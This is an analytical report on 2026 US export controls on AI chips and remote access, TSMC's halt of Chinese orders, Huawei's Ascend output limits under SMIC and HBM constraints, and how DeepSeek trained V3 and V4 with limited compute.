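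- **The designer is approved or authorised.** BIS approved 33 designers by name, including Nvidia, AMD, Apple and the Taiwanese companies MediaTek and Realtek. Other designers can be authorised if they have their headquarters in Taiwan or in one of a group of countries that mostly consists of American allies, and if they give the foundry information about themselves to pass on to BIS.
- **The foundry packages the chip itself.** It must do so outside China, Macau and the other embargoed countries, and confirm that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
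- **An approved packaging company does the work.** BIS named 24 of these, and their word on the transistor count is enough.

A company with a Chinese parent cannot be approved or authorised. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said this was because such companies could come under heavy pressure to mislead foundries about their chips. Authorisation is temporary. BIS (2026) moved the deadline for authorised designers to apply for approval to 31 December 2026, and those that apply later keep their status for only 180 days.

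The presumption depends on facts that companies can check. A foundry knows its process node and can learn the transistor count from whoever packages the chip. The limit of 30 billion transistors separates most phone processors, which have around 20 billion, from the A100, with 54 billion, and the H100, with 80 billion.

The transistor limit is still rough. At the A100's ratio of performance to transistors, a 7 nm chip with just under 30 billion transistors would have a TPP of about 2,760 and a performance density of 6.0. It would pass the transistor test, even though it would be controlled under the 2023 thresholds and somewhat faster on paper than the H20. A foundry that knew the chip's performance would still need a licence, but the rule exists because foundries often do not know it.

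### Chinese orders at TSMC after November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed this route for Chinese designers with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule released on 15 November 2026 that took effect four days later. (Because of an executive order, it uses "Super Intelligence" where earlier rules use "artificial intelligence".) The rule formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule but keeps the foreign direct product rule for AI chips, which applies worldwide. It also leaves the performance thresholds for individual chips unchanged, according to Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

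For designers from China and many other countries, BIS removed the two ways of rebutting the presumption that depend on a transistor count. National Law Review (2026) explains that a foundry must check both where the designer is located and where its ultimate parent is headquartered. If either location is in a listed country, the designer generally has to be approved or authorised. A Chinese-owned designer cannot be approved or authorised, so it needs a licence for nearly any advanced logic chip, apparently including one meant for a phone or a car. The requirement applies wherever the foundry would send the chip.

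The change also affects companies with no connection to China. Designers from Israel cannot be authorised. Unlike Chinese companies, they can apply for approval, but Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) warns that those without it face immediate disruption.

TSMC responded by telling staff to halt affected Chinese orders at 16 nm and below until the customer gets an American licence, according to two unnamed people in a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times as *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs*. They said that Chinese designers would generally be limited to 28 nm and 40 nm, without HBM or advanced packaging, and that TSMC would also examine their parent companies, major shareholders, packaging providers and shipping routes. TSMC said only that it would comply with the rules. The Financial Times had reported a day earlier that TSMC and Samsung had suspended some shipments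 to Chinese customers.

The halt matters most to Chinese AI chip designers that were still using TSMC's 7 nm process. At 28 nm, foundries in China can offer Chinese customers most of what TSMC does. A separate source told Reuters that some designers were still using the 7 nm process, but Reuters could not verify the arrangements, and nobody has published the number of wafers involved. These designers now depend on domestic foundries, whose progress is limited by American and allied controls on chipmaking equipment.

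TSMC obeys American law in these matters because Taiwan's own law is much weaker. Exporting AI chips to China without authorisation is not in itself a crime in Taiwan, so prosecutors have to charge suspected smugglers under other laws. On 12 October 2026 Kung Ming-hsin, Taiwan's economics minister, said that the government would add AI servers and the most advanced chips to its list of controlled goods. The Straits Times' *Taiwan to curb AI chip exports to China* reports that he linked the plan to commitments in Taiwan's trade agreement with the United States. Shipping restricted AI hardware to China would then be an offence under Taiwan's Foreign Trade Act, punishable by up to five years in prison, according to Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan targets illicit AI server exports to China with five-year prison terms*.

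Kung gave no starting date. If the plan goes ahead, it will probably affect server smuggling most, since TSMC already screens its customers. Taiwanese companies assemble many of the world's AI servers, and Taiwanese prosecutors can pursue a middleman in Taiwan far more easily than American prosecutors can.

### Renting chips from abroad

A Chinese developer can use a chip without owning it by sending its data and code to a data centre in another country, running the work there and downloading the result. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips as BIS tightened its controls on sales to China. Some of the chips were probably smuggled on to China, but the article suggests there was little reason to smuggle them when renting appeared to be legal.

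Under the November rule, an exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips to any foreign data centre if it knows that the centre provides, or will provide, more than 12,000,000 TPP to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another embargoed country. The limit applies to the combined TPP of all the chips those customers can access. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so 758 of them exceed the limit. Fewer of the newer chips are needed. National Law Review puts the number at 334 for Nvidia's B200 and 223 for its B300, and four of Nvidia's largest racks are enough.

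A cluster of 758 H100s is tiny for frontier AI. It would take about 52 years to repeat the training run of xAI's Grok 4 at the speed and utilisation assumed earlier. It is still large enough to train useful smaller models, test new methods or serve a moderate number of users. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let a customer import more than twice as much computing power, 26,900,000 TPP, each year without a licence.

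BIS counts separate sites together if they share computing work as one system. A Chinese developer might still rent 700 H100s from each of several unconnected operators, which would be enough for small experiments or for answering users' questions. To train one large model across them, it would have to connect the sites, which would then count as linked data centres. The rule does not cover facilities in the United States, because their chips have not been exported, so a Chinese company can apparently still rent an American cluster of any size without breaching it.

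The seller of the chips has to find out who the data centre's customers are and whether Chinese companies own or control them. If the data centre will not provide the information, BIS presumes that the seller knew of a forbidden use unless the seller can resolve the doubt. Holland & Knight point out that a seller may also need a licence if a data centre serves a non-Chinese company that is training models for a Chinese one.

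The control also applies after delivery. If an operator in Malaysia bought chips for local customers and later rents enough of them to a Chinese company to exceed the limit, the operator needs a licence for the change. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after 19 November, to obtain one. BIS will decide each application individually.

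BIS exempts chips that a data centre uses only for commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products to online shoppers, if the exporter reports the arrangement. The exemption does not cover systems that generate new content.

To curb smuggling, BIS now also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the buyer intends to do with them. Companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt if their suppliers report the shipments every month, so American cloud companies can keep building in Southeast Asia more easily than their local competitors can. Holland & Knight also list a new licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates that is not in BIS's own summary of the rule.

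### Whether BIS has the authority

Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) recounts that BIS advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing capacity over a network was not subject to its regulations. BIS reasoned that a company renting out computing time sends its customer no goods, software or technology. BIS also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have given it explicit power over remote access, but Congress has not passed it. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says BIS apparently thought it needed a new law, and calls the agency's authority for parts of the rule unclear.

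BIS can reply that it is controlling chips, not a service. American export law has long allowed it to refuse a shipment because of what the buyer will do with the goods, and running a data centre for Chinese customers is one such use. This argument is good for the duty on exporters at the time of sale, but weaker for an operator that bought its chips lawfully and later changes only its customers. In that case, BIS relies on the definition of a transfer within a foreign country, which includes a change in how the owner uses an item.

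Since October 2023 companies have needed a licence to export advanced chips "for an entity" based in China. In the most disputed passage, BIS maintains that these words always covered data centres where a Chinese company is the main remote user, with more than half of the computing power. It advises anyone who broke the rule on this reading to report the violation. National Law Review objects that this makes the prohibition retroactive, since many companies in Southeast Asia believed that renting was lawful. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls BIS's claims about earlier deployments contestable. The Southeast Asian companies' belief looks reasonable given BIS's older advice on cloud computing.

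The government seems to have been divided. The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale sees this unusual wording as a sign of disagreement between agencies.

A court may not decide soon whether the rule is lawful. The export control statute exempts BIS from the general law under which companies usually challenge federal regulations, so a company might have to wait until BIS penalises it and then contest the agency's authority in its defence. Few data-centre operators would want to risk a penalty, because BIS also decides whether they can buy more American chips. The rule could therefore change their behaviour even if part of it is unlawful.

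### Compute and military danger

BIS justifies the controls on military grounds. In its 2025 rule, it argues that the most capable AI models could help China design weapons of mass destruction, build autonomous weapons, and plan operations faster and more accurately. In the November rule, it also cites cyber-espionage, the theft of algorithms, and disinformation. BIS limits advanced chips because training and running such models takes many of them.

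The main objection to the controls is that compute is a poor proxy for military danger, because TPP measures how fast a chip can calculate, whatever the chip is used for. A drone can recognise a target with a small chip far below the thresholds, and missiles often use much older chips. American scientists designed today's nuclear warheads on machines with less computing power than a single H100. A Chinese hospital group or video service might need thousands of H100s and have no connection with the army.

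TPP is an incomplete measure of a chip's usefulness for AI because it leaves out memory, which often limits how quickly a trained model can generate text. The H20 has only 15% of the H100's TPP, but it reads from its memory faster and can be a good chip for running models. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) partly accepted this point in January, when it made chips such as Nvidia's H200 eligible for case-by-case licences and set a limit on memory bandwidth as well as a TPP limit of 21,000.

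A fixed limit will also permit more capable systems each year. As developers find more efficient methods, they will be able to train better models with 12,000,000 TPP than they can now.

The best defence of BIS's chip controls is that BIS has no better measure. The same frontier model can fix a company's software or search a foreign government's network for weaknesses. American inspectors cannot watch what Chinese companies do with their models, and the Chinese state can require those companies to help it. If BIS controlled only military uses, it would have to rely on buyers' promises. But BIS can count chips, and few companies make them.

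This argument is more convincing for some military uses than for others. Compute is a reasonable proxy for military capability where an army would benefit from the most capable models or from running very many copies of them, as in cyber operations and intelligence analysis. It is a bad proxy where the software fits on a small chip, as it does in drones, missiles and some other weapons. BIS names both kinds of use in its rules but does not estimate how much the controls would delay either.

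The controls may also have a wider purpose than the stated one. Morrison Foerster describes a long-term American effort to limit the compute available to Chinese companies for both civilian and military AI, as part of an economic and military struggle. Compute is a much better proxy for that aim, because limiting it limits frontier AI of every kind. But harm to civilian users would then be part of the policy's purpose, and BIS could not defend it as an unavoidable side effect of keeping weapons out of China's hands.

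The exemption for recommender systems is BIS's only attempt in the November rule to separate harmless from dangerous computing by purpose. It will be hard to enforce because a cluster that ranks videos can be switched to training a language model by changing the software, and an inspector would see the same chips in either case.

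## Huawei's effort to make AI chips without TSMC

Huawei, a Chinese maker of phones and telecoms equipment, designs the Ascend processors that are China's main alternative to Nvidia's. TSMC made the original Ascend 910 until September 2020, when American export controls stopped it from supplying Huawei. Huawei turned to SMIC, China's largest foundry, which was years behind TSMC and could not buy the same chipmaking machines. Huawei now ships hundreds of thousands of Ascends a year, but until recently many of them contained dies from TSMC and memory from South Korea.

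### The dies TSMC made for Huawei

In autumn 2024 TechInsights took apart Huawei's Atlas 300T A2 accelerator card and found that TSMC had made the die in its Ascend 910B processor. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC halts Ascend 910B shipments* notes that earlier reports had credited SMIC. The die closely resembled one that Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, had ordered from TSMC. TechSpot reports that two unnamed people told Reuters that Huawei had given its design to Sophgo, which passed it to TSMC. Sophgo denied having any direct business with Huawei. TSMC halted shipments to Sophgo. It later told investors that it had informed the American and Taiwanese authorities in October 2024 that a customer's chip might have been diverted.

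Lennart Heim, then a researcher at RAND, estimated that TSMC had made nearly 3 million dies to this design and that they most likely went to Huawei. SemiAnalysis puts the number at 2.9 million, enough for 800,000 Ascend 910Bs, which use one die each, and 1.05 million of the later 910Cs, which use two.

The Japan Times (2025) carried a Reuters report that TSMC might have to pay $1 billion or more to settle the US investigation. Epoch AI values the wafers at roughly $500 million, so $1 billion would be close to the maximum fine, which is twice the value of the transactions. No settlement appears to have become public since. Verdict reports that the US government put Sophgo on a trade blacklist in January 2025. Under the November 2026 foundry rule, a company trying to do what Sophgo did would have to hide its Chinese ownership as well as its customer.

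Huawei still had TSMC dies it had already obtained. In October 2025 TechInsights found TSMC dies in several samples of the 910C, together with older high-bandwidth memory from Samsung and SK hynix, according to Bloomberg Government's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025). Production figures for 2024 and 2025 are therefore a poor measure of what China could make by itself.

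### What SMIC can and cannot buy

Three governments restrict the machines that SMIC needs. The Dutch government has never allowed ASML to ship an EUV machine to China. In December 2020 the United States put SMIC on its Entity List, which means American firms need a licence to supply it. In October 2022 BIS also required a licence for American equipment bound for any Chinese plant that makes logic chips at 16/14 nm or below, and restricted Americans from servicing such plants.

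Japan followed the United States in July 2023 by requiring export licences for 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment, and the Netherlands did the same for ASML's more advanced DUV machines in September. American controls would have achieved much less without these restrictions, because SMIC could have replaced some American tools with Japanese ones and kept buying ASML's best DUV machines.

TSMC, Samsung and SK hynix could bring American tools into their Chinese plants freely until the end of 2025, but they now need a new licence each year, according to a Tom's Hardware article reposted by SoylentNews.

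The export controls have had large gaps. SemiAnalysis says SMIC and the memory maker CXMT have received tens of billions of dollars' worth of tools, and both still import chemicals that only foreign companies make. Huawei is building its own fabs, and SemiAnalysis reports that the controls do not cover all of them. A new plant under a new name can buy equipment until officials establish what it makes and for whom.

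Enforcement has also been slow. In February 2026 the American toolmaker Applied Materials agreed to pay $252 million for using its South Korean subsidiary to send ion implanters, machines that alter the electrical properties of silicon, to SMIC without licences. Novruz (2026), in *US Department of Commerce fines 'Applied Materials' $252 million*, reports 56 shipments worth about $126 million, all in 2021 and 2022. The fine was the largest the law allows, but SMIC had received the machines at least three years earlier.

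### Making 7 nm chips without EUV

The finest pattern that a lithography machine can print in one exposure depends on the wavelength of its light and on its lens:

smallest half-pitch = k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The half-pitch is half the distance from the centre of one line to the centre of the next. The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens collects, and k, which is about 0.28 in good practice, reflects the rest of the process. The best DUV machines have an aperture of 1.35, so with 193 nm light their smallest half-pitch is 0.28 × 193 ÷ 1.35 = 40 nm, or one line every 80 nm. A 7 nm-class chip needs some lines only about 40 nm apart. An EUV machine, with its much shorter wavelength, can print these in one exposure.

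SMIC has to print such a layer in stages. It can print every second line, etch those lines, coat the wafer again and then print the lines in between. Or it can deposit a thin film on both sides of each printed line and then remove the line, which leaves two lines in its place. It can repeat either method to make finer patterns.

Repeated patterning raises costs because each wafer occupies expensive machines for longer and needs more etching, cleaning and measuring. It lowers yield because each extra step can add defects and the patterns can be misaligned. If the lines and the gaps between them are each 20 nm wide, placing the second set of lines 4 nm off shrinks one gap to 16 nm and widens the next to 24 nm, which can cause a short circuit or a weak connection. SMIC takes about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a packaged Ascend, according to a JP Morgan estimate cited by Tom's Hardware,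 while TSMC takes about three months at similar nodes.

TSMC made its first 7 nm chips in 2018 with DUV alone, so the method can work well at that node, but it gets much harder at more advanced ones. TrendForce (2025) relayed a Taiwanese newspaper's report that SMIC's newer process, N+3, has a transistor density similar to TSMC's 6 nm but probably has worse yield and efficiency. Epoch AI puts N+3 at 113 million transistors per square millimetre, about half the density of the 3 nm process that Nvidia's Rubin uses, and expects SMIC to get no further than a 5 nm equivalent this decade.

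SMIC does not publish its yields. Epoch AI illustrates the problem by supposing that 70% of Huawei's phone chips work, each with an area of 137 mm². In the textbook model used earlier, where yield is e^(−A×D), this implies D = 0.26 defects per square centimetre. The number of dies that fit on a round wafer of diameter d is roughly

N = πd² ÷ 4S − πd ÷ √(2S)

where S is the area of one die and the second term removes the incomplete dies at the edge. The table compares this defect rate with the 0.1 used earlier for a mature process, on a 300 mm wafer. It again assumes that defects fall at random, and it counts only dies that have none.

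| Die | Dies per wafer | Good dies at D = 0.1 | Good dies at D = 0.26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C, about 665 mm² | 80 | 41 | 14 |
| Ascend 950, about 400 mm² | 143 | 96 | 51 |

At the higher defect rate, a wafer yields enough good dies for seven 910Cs or 25 of the newer Ascend 950s. Both chips use two dies, but the 950's are smaller. Even so, a wafer yields more than twice as much working silicon from 950 dies as from 910C dies. Epoch AI suggests this is probably why Huawei made the dies smaller when it could no longer rely on TSMC.

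### How many Ascends Huawei makes

According to The Decoder, SemiAnalysis projected that Huawei would ship 805,000 Ascend chips in 2025, up from 507,000 in 2024. SemiAnalysis modelled Huawei's stock of TSMC dies, SMIC's capacity and the supply of memory. Epoch AI estimates production of 800,000 for 2025, but it uses some of the same data, so the close agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the estimates were independent.

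Estimates for 2026 span a wider range. In September 2025, people familiar with Huawei's plans told Bloomberg that the company would make about 600,000 910Cs and up to 1.6 million Ascend dies of all kinds in 2026, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026*. At two dies per processor, 1.6 million dies would make at most 800,000 processors. The figures included dies already in stock and allowed for production failures, according to a version of the report on MEXC News.

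Epoch AI's median estimate for 2026 is 1.5 million. It works out how many processors each source of memory could support and adds them up:

- 750,000 Ascend 950PRs, which use a slower memory than HBM.
- 430,000 910Cs with foreign HBM that Huawei had stockpiled, stretched by smuggled supplies in 2025.
- 240,000 Ascend 950DTs with Chinese HBM.
- 80,000 950DTs with smuggled HBM.

The first figure is Huawei's reported plan. The last is Epoch AI's estimate of smuggled memory, which it infers from unusual jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors and calls highly speculative.

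Shipments in the first half of 2026 suggest that Bloomberg's figure was too low. The research firm IDC counted 572,000 Huawei accelerators delivered to Chinese data centres from January to June, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier, according to Exame's *A Nvidia perde terreno na China. Até onde as chinesas podem avançar?* (2026). If Huawei ships the same number in the second half, its total for the year will be about 1.14 million. To reach 1.5 million, it would have to ship about 930,000 in the second half, a steep but possible increase.

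Even the highest of these figures is small next to Nvidia's output. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's 1.5 million Ascends would equal 880,000 H100s in computing power, while Nvidia's expected 5.9 million chips would equal 23 million. Huawei would produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, or about 6% at the end of the estimate's range most favorable to Huawei.

### Why memory is the main limit

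SMIC seems to have enough wafers for this output even if its yields are poor. If it made every die in Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 at the higher defect rate above, the 1.07 million 950s would take about 42,000 wafers and the 430,000 910Cs about 61,000. If one package in five then failed, as Epoch AI assumes for earlier Ascends, Huawei would need 129,000 wafers in the year, or about 10,800 a month.

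SemiAnalysis conservatively estimates that SMIC can process 60,000 wafers a month at 7 nm and below in 2026, so Ascends would take 18% of them. The Japanese newspaper Nikkei reported that China makes fewer than 20,000 wafers of relatively advanced chips, apparently per month, and aims for 100,000 within one to two years (carried by ARY News in *Top Chinese chipmakers plan to boost advanced chip output, Nikkei reports*, 2026). If Nikkei's figure is right, Ascends would need more than half of China's current output. Supply would be tight, because Huawei's phone chips use the same family of processes, as do the AI chips of Cambricon, a Chinese rival that aims to make half a million of them in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware.

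Dylan Patel, who runs SemiAnalysis, argued on ChinaTalk's *Dylan Breaks Huawei and Tariffs Right* that SMIC could make millions of Ascends even at a 20% yield. The calculation above broadly supports him. Low yield makes each Ascend more expensive, but a shortage of HBM keeps Huawei from finishing more.

Huawei postponed the shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) by stockpiling. American officials discussed restricting HBM for months before they did so in December 2024, and Chinese companies used the time to import about 13 million stacks. Each 910C chip needs eight stacks, so this was enough for about 1.6 million chips before losses. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026.

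CXMT is the main domestic replacement for foreign HBM. Epoch AI uses SemiAnalysis's projections that CXMT will increase the wafers it devotes to HBM from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 by the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. A smaller company, XMC, makes perhaps a tenth as much. Chinese HBM is about two generations behind the best, and Huawei has to share it with Cambricon, Alibaba and other chip designers.

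Huawei's own descriptions make its supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) look better than it is. In September 2025 it announced memory for its Ascend 950PR chip that Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reveals long-range Ascend chip roadmap* described as in-house HBM. Epoch AI thinks this memory is closer to LPDDR, the cheaper kind used in phones, because a purported photograph shows it too far from the logic dies for HBM. The 950PR has the same memory capacity as the 910C but half the bandwidth. Huawei has sensibly aimed it at processing users' prompts, which needs more arithmetic and less memory traffic than generating answers.

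Epoch AI estimates that with Chinese HBM alone, Huawei would make the equivalent of about a million H100s in 2028, roughly 1% of Nvidia's output that year. By then, the weak performance of each chip would hold Huawei back more than it had before, and memory less. In an optimistic scenario for 2030, with 18 times as much Chinese wafer capacity for HBM as at the end of 2026, Huawei would make the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s. That is still less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2028.

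### A Chinese EUV machine

With a Chinese-made EUV machine, SMIC would no longer need repeated patterning on most layers. Chinese engineers have reportedly assembled a prototype, partly by reverse engineering existing equipment, but it had not produced a chip as of January 2026, according to an article on SoylentNews.

China still has much work to do on its EUV machines. ASML's machines make EUV light by firing a laser at tens of thousands of tin droplets every second. Because air and glass absorb the light, it has to travel through a vacuum and reflect off extremely smooth mirrors. A machine for mass production must also expose more than a hundred wafers an hour and place each layer within a few nanometres of the last. ASML delivered its first experimental EUV machines in 2006, but chips made with EUV didn't reach the market in volume until 2019. China may be quicker because it knows which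 approach works and can hire experienced people, but Epoch AI's view that Chinese EUV machines are unlikely to matter before 2030 seems reasonable.

### Linking more chips together

Huawei makes up for weaker processors by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 system uses optical cables to join 384 of its 910C processors across 16 racks, so they can work on one task almost like a single machine. Nvidia's comparable product, the NVL72, joins 72 GPUs in one rack. The CloudMatrix has a theoretical peak of about 300 quadrillion 16-bit operations a second, compared with about 180 quadrillion for an NVL72 with Blackwell chips.

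The CloudMatrix draws roughly 560 kilowatts, 3.9 times as much as the NVL72's 145 or so, but is only 1.7 times as fast, so it uses 2.3 times as much electricity per operation. Running it at full power for a year takes 4.9 gigawatt-hours, while Nvidia racks with the same total speed would take about 2.1. At an assumed price of 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the difference costs about $220,000 a year, which is small compared with the price of the hardware. If each processor cost $20,000, as Epoch AI assumes for the newer 950DT, the CloudMatrix's 384 processors would cost $7.7 million.

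China can afford the electricity, but the chips are harder to obtain. About 120 Blackwell GPUs match the CloudMatrix's peak speed, so Huawei needs more than three of its processors to match each of Nvidia's. Larger clusters let developers run larger jobs but don't increase the total number of chips. Huawei said in September 2026 that customers had deployed over 1,000 of its 910C clusters, according to City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up* (2026). If each had 384 processors, the clusters would contain more than 384,000 in total, a large share of all the 910Cs Huawei has made.

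Huawei's next system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, connects up to 8,192 chips, and a version planned for 2027 connects 15,488. All the chips in the CloudMatrix can exchange data at full speed at once, but those in an 8,192-chip system cannot, because data between distant chips has to pass through several shared and possibly congested links. Programmers can avoid some of the delay by keeping the heaviest traffic between neighbouring chips. Epoch AI says that Huawei has not published measurements of how well the system handles this traffic, and that failures will be more frequent with so many optical parts than in a single rack.

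### Whether the controls created a rival

Critics of the controls argue that the United States has given Huawei a market it could not have won from Nvidia. IDC's figures offer some support for this, with Nvidia's shipments to Chinese data centres falling 44% in the first half of 2026, to 678,000, while Huawei's nearly doubled. Eric Xu, one of Huawei's chairmen, has since claimed that Ascend outsells Nvidia in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). Having more customers also helps Huawei improve its software, which is still far less mature than Nvidia's, because developers with no better choice find the faults and often help fix them. The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back* reports that the November 2026 restrictions have turned home-grown chips from a back-up plan into a priority for Chinese technology companies.

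Supporters of the controls reply that China was already trying to replace foreign chips. It set up a national semiconductor fund in 2014 and made self-sufficiency a goal of its industrial policy in 2015. Huawei announced the Ascend 910 in 2018, before the United States restricted the company. The Chinese government has also discouraged Chinese companies from buying Nvidia's chips even when the United States allowed the sale, so American policy alone does not explain Huawei's growth.

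Huawei's chips still trail Nvidia's. The Ascend 950 performs about half as many 8-bit operations a second as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022, and Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind until at least 2030. Huawei has moved up the launch of the training version of its next chip, the Ascend 960, by three quarters to early 2027. But *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) notes that the company also admitted it could not meet demand, and an earlier launch does not provide more memory. The gap is narrower for writing long answers, because at the prices Epoch AI assumes, the 950DT and Nvidia's B300 offer the same memory bandwidth per dollar.

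Both sides have a point, partly because they tend to have different controls in mind. Limits on Nvidia's sales give Huawei customers, while limits on lithography machines and HBM restrict how many chips Huawei can make and how good they are. The critics' argument is strong against the sales limits but weaker against the limits on machines and HBM, since Huawei would probably have made more and better Ascends if SMIC had been free to buy EUV machines.

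The equipment controls could have a similar side effect over a longer period. According to the SoylentNews article, Beijing has told chipmakers to use Chinese tools for half of their new capacity, which guarantees Chinese toolmakers business that might otherwise have gone to American, Dutch and Japanese firms. Huawei also plans to work around the limits on its lithography by stacking two layers of logic, a technique it calls LogicFolding. Most of the machines that bond the layers are outside the export controls. The first Ascend chip built this way is due in 2030, about two years after Nvidia is expected to stack logic made on a much more advanced process.

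## What Chinese developers build with limited computing power

Chinese developers have far fewer advanced chips than their American rivals, but the leading ones release models that are only months behind the frontier on standard tests. The best-known developer is DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company that grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer. DeepSeek's models are open-weight, meaning that it publishes their trained parameters so anyone with enough hardware can run them. It also describes its methods and some of its costs in unusual detail.

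### What V3 cost to train

DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and claimed that it performed about as well as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two leading American models. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), training took 2.788 million GPU-hours on a cluster of 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China with slower connections between chips. At an assumed rent of $2 per GPU-hour, this comes to $5.576 million.

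That figure covers only the model's final training. DeepSeek says it leaves out earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. It also leaves out salaries and the price of the cluster. If each H800 cost $30,000, the chips alone would have cost about $61 million.

A rough check supports the number of GPU-hours, which some people doubted. Training takes about six operations per token (a fragment of a word) for each parameter in use. V3 uses 37 billion parameters at a time and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the main training took about 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion = 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Over the 2.664 million GPU-hours that DeepSeek reports for this stage, each chip would have averaged about 340 trillion operations a second. That is 35% of the H800's peak speed with 16-bit numbers, which is an ordinary rate.

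Meta used 30.84 million H100 GPU-hours to train Llama 3.1 405B, 11 times as many GPU-hours as DeepSeek used to train V3. According to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), Llama's performance is comparable to V3's or worse.

### How V3 saves compute

Most of the saving comes from a design called mixture of experts. An ordinary language model uses all its parameters to process every token. V3 divides most of each layer into many small networks, called experts. For each token, a component called a router scores the experts, selects the few with the highest scores and combines their outputs. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 5.5% of them for each token. Llama 3.1 uses all of its 405 billion, about 11 times as many as V3 uses per token, and Meta trained it on a similar amount of text. The difference in active parameters therefore explains nearly all of the difference in GPU-hours.

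The design also has drawbacks. All 671 billion parameters must be held in memory across many chips, and each token must be sent to the chips that hold its experts. If the router sends too many tokens to a few experts, their chips fall behind while the others wait. To prevent this, DeepSeek gives each expert a bias that affects only which experts the router chooses. After every training step, it slightly lowers the bias of overloaded experts and raises that of underused ones. DeepSeek also wrote software that moves tokens between chips during calculation, so that slow connections cause less delay.

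V3 also does most of its arithmetic with 8-bit numbers. These take half as much memory as 16-bit numbers, and an H800 can multiply them twice as fast. But eight bits can represent only 256 different values, so rounding errors can build up and spoil a long training run. To limit these errors, DeepSeek divides the numbers into small blocks, gives each block its own scale and keeps the most sensitive calculations at higher precision.

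Compressed attention memory helps mainly when the model is answering users. To write each new token, a language model uses two sets of numbers, called keys and values, for every earlier token. It stores them to avoid recalculating them. In a long text this store, the KV cache, can fill the high-bandwidth memory that Huawei struggles to obtain. V3 stores a short summary of each token and reconstructs the keys and values from it. Each layer stores 576 numbers per token, compared with 32,768 for the same design without compression. Many other models already save memory by sharing keys and values, and typically store about 2,048 numbers per token in each layer, about 3.6 times as many as V3.

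### From R1 to V4

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a version of V3 that reasons at length before it answers. DeepSeek gave the model problems with checkable answers and reinforced the reasoning that led to correct answers. The company later said this training cost $294,000, on top of the cost of V3.

DeepSeek released a preview of V4 in April 2026, in two sizes. According to DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active, and was trained on 33 trillion tokens. V4-Flash has 284 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active, and was trained on 32 trillion tokens. By the rule of six operations per active parameter per token, V4-Pro's main training took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations. That is three times the figure for V3 but a fiftieth of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, which is slightly higher because it includes later stages of training.

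V4 shrinks the KV cache further by merging neighbouring tokens into shared entries. Some layers then use only the entries that seem relevant, while others merge many more tokens into each entry and use every entry. DeepSeek says that for a text of a million tokens, the cache is about 2% of its size in a common design. In a 60-layer model of that design, the cache would need about 246 gigabytes, more than three H100s can hold, compared with about five gigabytes at 2%.

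### Which chips trained V4

DeepSeek has not said which chips it used to train V4, and other accounts conflict. On the day DeepSeek released the model, Huawei said that its chips had been used for part of V4-Flash's training, as Baptista reported for Reuters. Two months earlier, a senior Trump administration official had said that DeepSeek trained its upcoming model on Blackwells, which Nvidia is barred from selling to China, and that the chips were probably in Inner Mongolia. Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026) notes that the official would not say how the government got this information.

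The Information had already reported that smugglers installed Blackwells in data centres abroad, let inspectors see them, then dismantled them and shipped them to China for DeepSeek. Its sources were unnamed, according to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025). Nvidia replied that it had seen no evidence and that "such smuggling seems farfetched", according to TechCentral.ie. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* also concludes that DeepSeek trained the model on Nvidia chips, but says the company is limited to the older Hopper generation.

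DeepSeek probably did most of V4-Pro's training on Nvidia chips and a smaller part on Huawei's. It may have used smuggled Blackwells, but it did not need them for the main training run. At the speed it reported for V3, its old cluster of 2,048 H800s could have finished that run in a little over five months.

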